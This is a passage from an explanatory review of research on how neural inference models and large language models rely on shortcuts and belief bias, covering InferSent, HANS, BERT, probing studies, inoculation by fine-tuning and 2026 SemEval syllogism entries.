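Dasgupta returned to belief bias at DeepMind, this time with large language models, which learn by predicting text. She was joint first author of *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), a preprint later published in a journal as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). A content effect is a difference in accuracy that depends on an argument's subject matter rather than its logical form.

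One of their three tasks adapts the 2018 comparisons. The model or person reads "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." and chooses between "seas are bigger than puddles", which is believable, and "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows. People and all five language models did well, and the researchers found no significant effect of believability on accuracy, although the models were less confident when the correct answer contradicted common knowledge. The task is easier than the original in one way, because the two answers in this example differ by a word rather than in word order, so always choosing the opposite adjective would give the correct answer.

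Belief mattered much more with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Most people see that "all students read" and "some people who read are professors" don't imply that some students are professors. But if the second premise is "some people who read write essays", many accept the equally invalid conclusion that some students write essays. Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in every model they tested. The models might have copied it from human writing, or acquired it because believable statements are more common in text and assigning them higher probability improves prediction. The second explanation is close to the ecological one for InferSent's heuristics.

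The preprint is among the works that informed a 2026 competition, Task 11 of SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language systems. Entrants had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether they were plausible. The ranking rewarded high accuracy and a small content effect, measured as an average gap in accuracy between groups of arguments.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report that a small four-billion-parameter model by itself reached 84% accuracy on the English syllogisms, with a content effect of 14.67 points. When the model only translated each argument into logical notation and a theorem-proving program judged it, accuracy rose to about 96% and the content effect fell to 2.28. They also simulated an unbiased model and found that chance alone produces a content effect of a few points on a test of 191 syllogisms.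 Only four submissions had a larger effect than chance would explain.

In another entry, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on syllogisms with abstract placeholders in place of real-world terms. It scored 96.34% with a content effect of 2.15. This training is nearly the reverse of the biased-exposure experiment, because placeholders give no hint about the answer and the model has to use the syllogism's form. Within this one narrow task, at least, better-designed data reduced the influence of content without covering every word in every context.

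Larger models can also apply a comparison to new names without special training. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models two facts about three people or things and asked about a relation the facts implied, such as who is older. Most models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably, and replacing the names with random three-letter strings made little difference.

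The researchers then looked at how the models did this. In one experiment, they gave a model the facts that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. They then replaced the model's internal record of the name Beth with that of Eve, from a different family. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had stored the family's structure separately from the names, and the same was true in the ordering tasks. InferSent's trouble with group B suggests that it never fully made this separation.

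A random string has no associations that could conflict with the premises, but with familiar things the conflict can persist. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the language models they tested were better at chains of comparisons that agreed with world knowledge than at chains that contradicted it. They also trained small networks from scratch to compare items whose order changed from one example to the next. When the training questions covered only neighbouring items, the networks learned to look up the matching pair and could not work out the rest of the order. The networks learned to infer indirect comparisons once the training questions required it.

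## How the work compares with other tests of language models, then and now

Around 2018, several groups besides Dasgupta's suspected that neural networks scored well on NLI without doing much inference. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by giving a text classifier only the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which covers many genres of text instead of SNLI's photo captions, it scored about 54%, against 35% for the most common label.

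The classifier had no premise to infer from, so it must have relied on the crowd workers' writing habits. "Cat" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Some habits may come from the instructions, which include an example about two dogs in a field. Its entailed caption contains "animals outdoors" and its neutral one contains "to catch a stick". In the dataset, "outdoors" is a sign of entailment and clauses of purpose are a sign of a neutral label.

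Other datasets had the same problem as SNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets, and on six their model did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. According to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), they found the largest bias in datasets for which people had written the hypotheses, above all SNLI.

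Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test set by whether their classifier had labelled each pair correctly. Three leading NLI models scored 92% to 93% on the pairs it got right and 69% to 73% on the pairs it got wrong. The models evidently did more than read the hypothesis, but much of their success came from the easy pairs. The paper cites the 2018 study by Dasgupta and colleagues as parallel work that reached a matching conclusion. But the two teams found different shortcuts, because the overlap and antonym heuristics found by Dasgupta's team depend on comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

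### Other tests of word order

InferSent beat Bowman and colleagues' order-free model on SNLI by more than nine points, but Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) found in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* that word order accounts for very little of the difference. They retrained three models after replacing their recurrent layers with layers that ignore word order. One of the three, RSE, closely resembles InferSent, with bidirectional LSTMs and max pooling. Its SNLI accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.0%, still about as good as InferSent's. The other two models lost between five and six points.

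Nie and colleagues then tested seven models on altered SNLI captions. For 971 pairs, they made the hypothesis by swapping the subject and object of the premise, which usually produces a contradiction. For another 1,783, they added an adjective to one noun in the premise and to a different noun in the hypothesis, which usually makes the pair neutral. The models scored 85% to 88% on ordinary SNLI pairs, but they labelled 85% to 99.7% of the swapped pairs as entailments and at most 5.5% as contradictions. People judged 84% of a sample of 100 swapped pairs to be contradictions.

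InferSent made the same error on the same-type comparisons. Here, models of several designs failed on the swapped captions, which came from SNLI itself, so unfamiliar sentences can't explain the error.

The group also added altered pairs to the training data of one model, ESIM, which reads both sentences with LSTMs and matches their words.

| ESIM's training data | Swapped subject and object | Moved adjective |
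|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 2.1% correct | 4.8% correct |
| SNLI and swapped pairs | 99.1% correct | 6.5% correct |
| SNLI and moved-adjective pairs | 1.0% correct | 99.6% correct |

Each kind of training fixed the model's failures on the matching test, but barely improved its results on the other test or made them worse. ESIM is a different model from InferSent, but its results give little reason to expect InferSent's perfect score on comparisons to carry over to other sentences that depend on word order.

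Because every template covers only one rule, Nie and colleagues also looked for a test among natural sentences. They trained a simple classifier on the words of each pair, without order, and noted the highest probability it gave to a wrong label:

*f*(*x*, *c*\*) = max *p*(*c* | *x*) over all labels *c* other than the correct label *c*\*.

They kept the pairs that scored at least 0.7, meaning that the words pointed strongly to a wrong answer. SNLI had 999 such pairs. RSE got 52.7% of them right and ESIM 55.3%, compared with 40% to 44% for the versions without recurrent layers and 80.8% for people.

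These sentences are more varied than the comparisons, but it is less certain what they measure. One of the group's examples depends on knowing that "not standing" and "sitting" describe the same state, which is partly a matter of vocabulary. The human score is also lower than the 88.3% for the whole development set, so some labels may be doubtful. Neither doubt applies to the 50% ceiling on the comparisons.

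### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, also used templates but covered many more sentence types. They describe their work as following a proof of concept by Dasgupta and colleagues. Their test set, HANS, targets three heuristics that each lead a model to answer "entailment" too often. They also tested BERT, a newer kind of model that learns from a large amount of ordinary text before it is trained on NLI.

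| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 16% |

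HANS has 30,000 pairs, and each heuristic gives the right answer for half of its pairs. Every pair is labeled either entailment or non-entailment, so chance is 50%. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, where they had counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics are right, but 0% on pairs with subject and object swapped. The other three models did worse than BERT overall.

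Crowd workers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, while three trained linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were equally accurate on entailments and non-entailments, so they do not seem to have followed the same heuristics as the models.

Retraining affected BERT much as it had affected InferSent. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, BERT made almost no errors on HANS. They then left some sentence types out of the added pairs. When these pairs included passive premises only as non-entailments, BERT mislabelled every entailed passive, though it had labelled them all correctly before. This resembles context-tying, in which InferSent did worse on phrases that appeared in only one context in its training data. In both cases, the model relied on a feature of the sentence that predicted the label in the new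 training data.

McCoy and colleagues also ran BERT on same-type pairs from the Comparisons dataset. It classified every entailment correctly, but only 28% of the reversed sentences with short noun phrases and 26% of those with long ones. Its accuracy on the short noun phrases, averaged over the two labels, was therefore 64%, so BERT used word order in at least some of these pairs. InferSent had classified fewer than 1% of the reversed sentences correctly, though McCoy and colleagues scored BERT more leniently, accepting "neutral" as well as "contradiction".

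After BERT was trained on HANS-like pairs, the two figures rose to 73% and 33%. HANS has no comparisons, so BERT had applied something it learned to a new kind of sentence, which ESIM had failed to do. Either BERT's earlier training on ordinary text or the variety of examples in HANS could explain the difference.

### What an embedding contains and what a system uses

All these tests are behavioural, meaning that researchers give a system sentences and look at its answers. In probing, researchers instead examine the model's internal representations. They keep the trained model fixed, compute its embeddings for many sentences and train a small classifier to predict some property of each sentence from its embedding. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the embeddings must contain information about the property.

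In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) probed a version of InferSent that was trained on SNLI and had embeddings of 2,400 numbers instead of 4,096. Each probing classifier learned from 4,000 examples, and chance accuracy was 50%.

| Question about the sentence | Averaged word vectors | InferSent |
|---|---|---|
| Does this noun come before this verb? | 55.0% | 86.4% |
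| Is this verb negated? | 50.9% | 97.2% |
| Does this noun name whoever performs the action? | 51.3% | 50.1% |

The first row supports a serious objection to the conclusions of Dasgupta and colleagues. A wrong label shows that InferSent as a whole did not use word order correctly, but the embeddings may have contained information about word order that the classifier had learned from SNLI to ignore.

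The first row is closer than the last to the comparison task, because in "X is more Y than Z" position is enough to identify each noun's role. However, the first row concerns a noun and a verb, not two nouns. The last row seems to favour Dasgupta and colleagues, since InferSent's embeddings gave no usable information about who did what, but Ettinger and colleagues deliberately used passives and relative clauses so that position was a poor guide to a noun's role.

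Retraining InferSent on comparisons fixed the errors, but it changed the encoder and the classifier together, so the result does not show which of them caused the errors. A better test would keep the original encoder fixed and train only a new classifier on the comparisons. High accuracy would mean that the original embeddings already contained the necessary information. This matters to anyone who reuses the embeddings for another task, because they will train a new classifier anyway.

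Other systems also seem to contain information that they fail to use. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) describe a translation system in which a classifier could identify the tense from the embeddings about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. McCoy and colleagues suspect a similar gap in BERT. Because other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, they attribute its 0% accuracy on sentences with the two swapped largely to training on MultiNLI, which seldom required that knowledge. This explanation has less support for InferSent, since they also cite a study that found little compositional structure in its embeddings. The title of Dasgupta's 2018 paper refers to evaluating sentence embeddings, but the experiments show only that the embeddings and classifier fail in combination.

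### Retraining as a diagnosis

Dasgupta and colleagues retrained InferSent to find out whether its failures came from its training data or its design. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this into a general method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tune a model on a few examples from a test it fails, then measure its accuracy on both that test and the original one. If the model does well on both, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the model itself has a weakness. If the original score drops, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels are distributed differently or because one has shortcuts that the other lacks.

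In one test, the hypotheses ended with the irrelevant words "and true is true", which lower the word overlap. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between this test and MultiNLI. Fine-tuning on misspelled sentences hardly helped. On a test of numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples but lost accuracy on MultiNLI. It had probably not learned arithmetic, since a few simple rules are enough to score above 80% on that test. For example, "more than" or "less than" occurs in 35% of the hypotheses, and 95% of those pairs are neutral.

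The fine-tuned InferSent also mastered the new test but got worse at SNLI, and the lack of neutral comparisons is the kind of label mismatch that Liu and colleagues describe. They warn that if a model masters a test quickly but its original score falls, the test probably covers only one aspect of a phenomenon. That fits the comparisons, with their grid of four answers. But Dasgupta and colleagues used about 40,000 comparisons, so their results don't show how quickly InferSent could have learned the rule.

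Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, applied a version of the method to eight artificial datasets. One covers comparatives and involves comparing heights, which requires more than noticing a swap. In one example, the premise is that John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and that Mitchell is as tall as John. The hypothesis that Erik is taller than Gordon could be true or false, so the pair is neutral.

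At each stage, Richardson and colleagues chose the training settings with the best average score on the old and new tasks. BERT's average on the six logic datasets, one of which covers comparatives, rose from 47.3% to 98.0%, while its MultiNLI score fell by only 1.3 points. The test used names absent from the added training data. Augmented InferSent had scored only 82% on comparisons with unseen nouns, though the tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly. The older models lost much more of their original accuracy when they learned comparatives, so a model's design and earlier training affect how easily extra data can correct it.

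### Shortcut learning and the situation in 2026

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped findings like these, from language and other fields, under the name "shortcut learning." Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, follows them in defining shortcuts as features that predict the label in training but stop predicting it when conditions change. What Dasgupta and colleagues call an ecologically valid heuristic is nearly the same thing, though their term puts the emphasis on the rule being reasonable where the model learned it rather than on its failure elsewhere.

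A weak point in their argument was inferring from a correlation in SNLI that InferSent had learned a rule. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this kind of inference for BERT and a stronger related model, RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI. They found ten surface features that correlate with a label, including word overlap and negation. A language model then edited sentence pairs to remove a feature without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the edits. If the classifier gave the associated label a lower probability after the edit, it had been relying on the feature.

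BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it correlates strongly with its label. So the counts from SNLI make it plausible that InferSent uses the three heuristics, but confirming this would require an editing test of this kind.

HANS remains difficult for these models. With standard training, BERT scored about 52% overall. If it got 95% to 100% of the entailments right, as in 2019, it was right on only about 5% to 10% of the pairs where the heuristics mislead. The best remedy that Ravuru and Srivastava tried raised BERT's overall score to 65% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. It trains a simple model on the shortcuts alone and gives less weight to examples that this model gets right. Because it uses no HANS examples, it is a harder test of generalisation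 than the retraining that brought BERT close to 100%.

Removing a single shortcut can also do harm. In Alavi's simplified model, each feature has a strength, and the model classifies an input correctly if

core + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts > 0.

Here, "core" is the strength of the feature the model should use. Suppose core is 1, overlap has strength 1.5 and antonyms have strength 1. For a contradiction with high overlap and an antonym, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the model answers correctly. If training removes its reliance on antonyms, the sum falls to −0.5 and it answers wrongly. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst-affected group never falls in this model, though accuracy on other groups can. The supporting experiments used images, but ESIM showed a similar side effect when training on moved adjectives made it slightly worse at swapped subjects and objects.

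BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and their HANS scores don't predict how current large language models would do, many of which can apply a comparison to invented names. But newer data still contains shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses correctly labelled 88% of NLI pairs written by GPT-4, compared with 72% of the SNLI pairs. GPT-4 may have reproduced the crowd workers' habits more consistently than the workers did.

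Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals correlate with which answer people preferred. They did not test whether models trained on such preferences use these cues.

### Reversals in newer text embeddings

Sentence embeddings are still widely used, for example in search engines that look for texts of similar meaning. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tests them on changes that include swapped roles and negation. Its program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph and generates a new sentence from it. "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model should place the original closer to a paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the altered sentence.

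The finished test has about 13,200 altered sentences, including roughly 2,100 with swapped roles and 4,900 with an added negation. Two people checked samples and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of cases. An automatic NLI model had already discarded every sentence that it did not confidently label a contradiction of the original. If that model tends to fail to detect swapped roles, as the models of 2018 did, the hardest swaps may be missing from the test.

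A failure on this test also has more than one possible cause. The altered sentence usually shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. An embedding model could encode the swap of the snake and the tiger and still place the altered sentence closer to the original, because "serpent" and the passive voice moved the paraphrase further away. The more-less comparisons avoid this problem because the entailed and contradicted hypotheses contain the same words.
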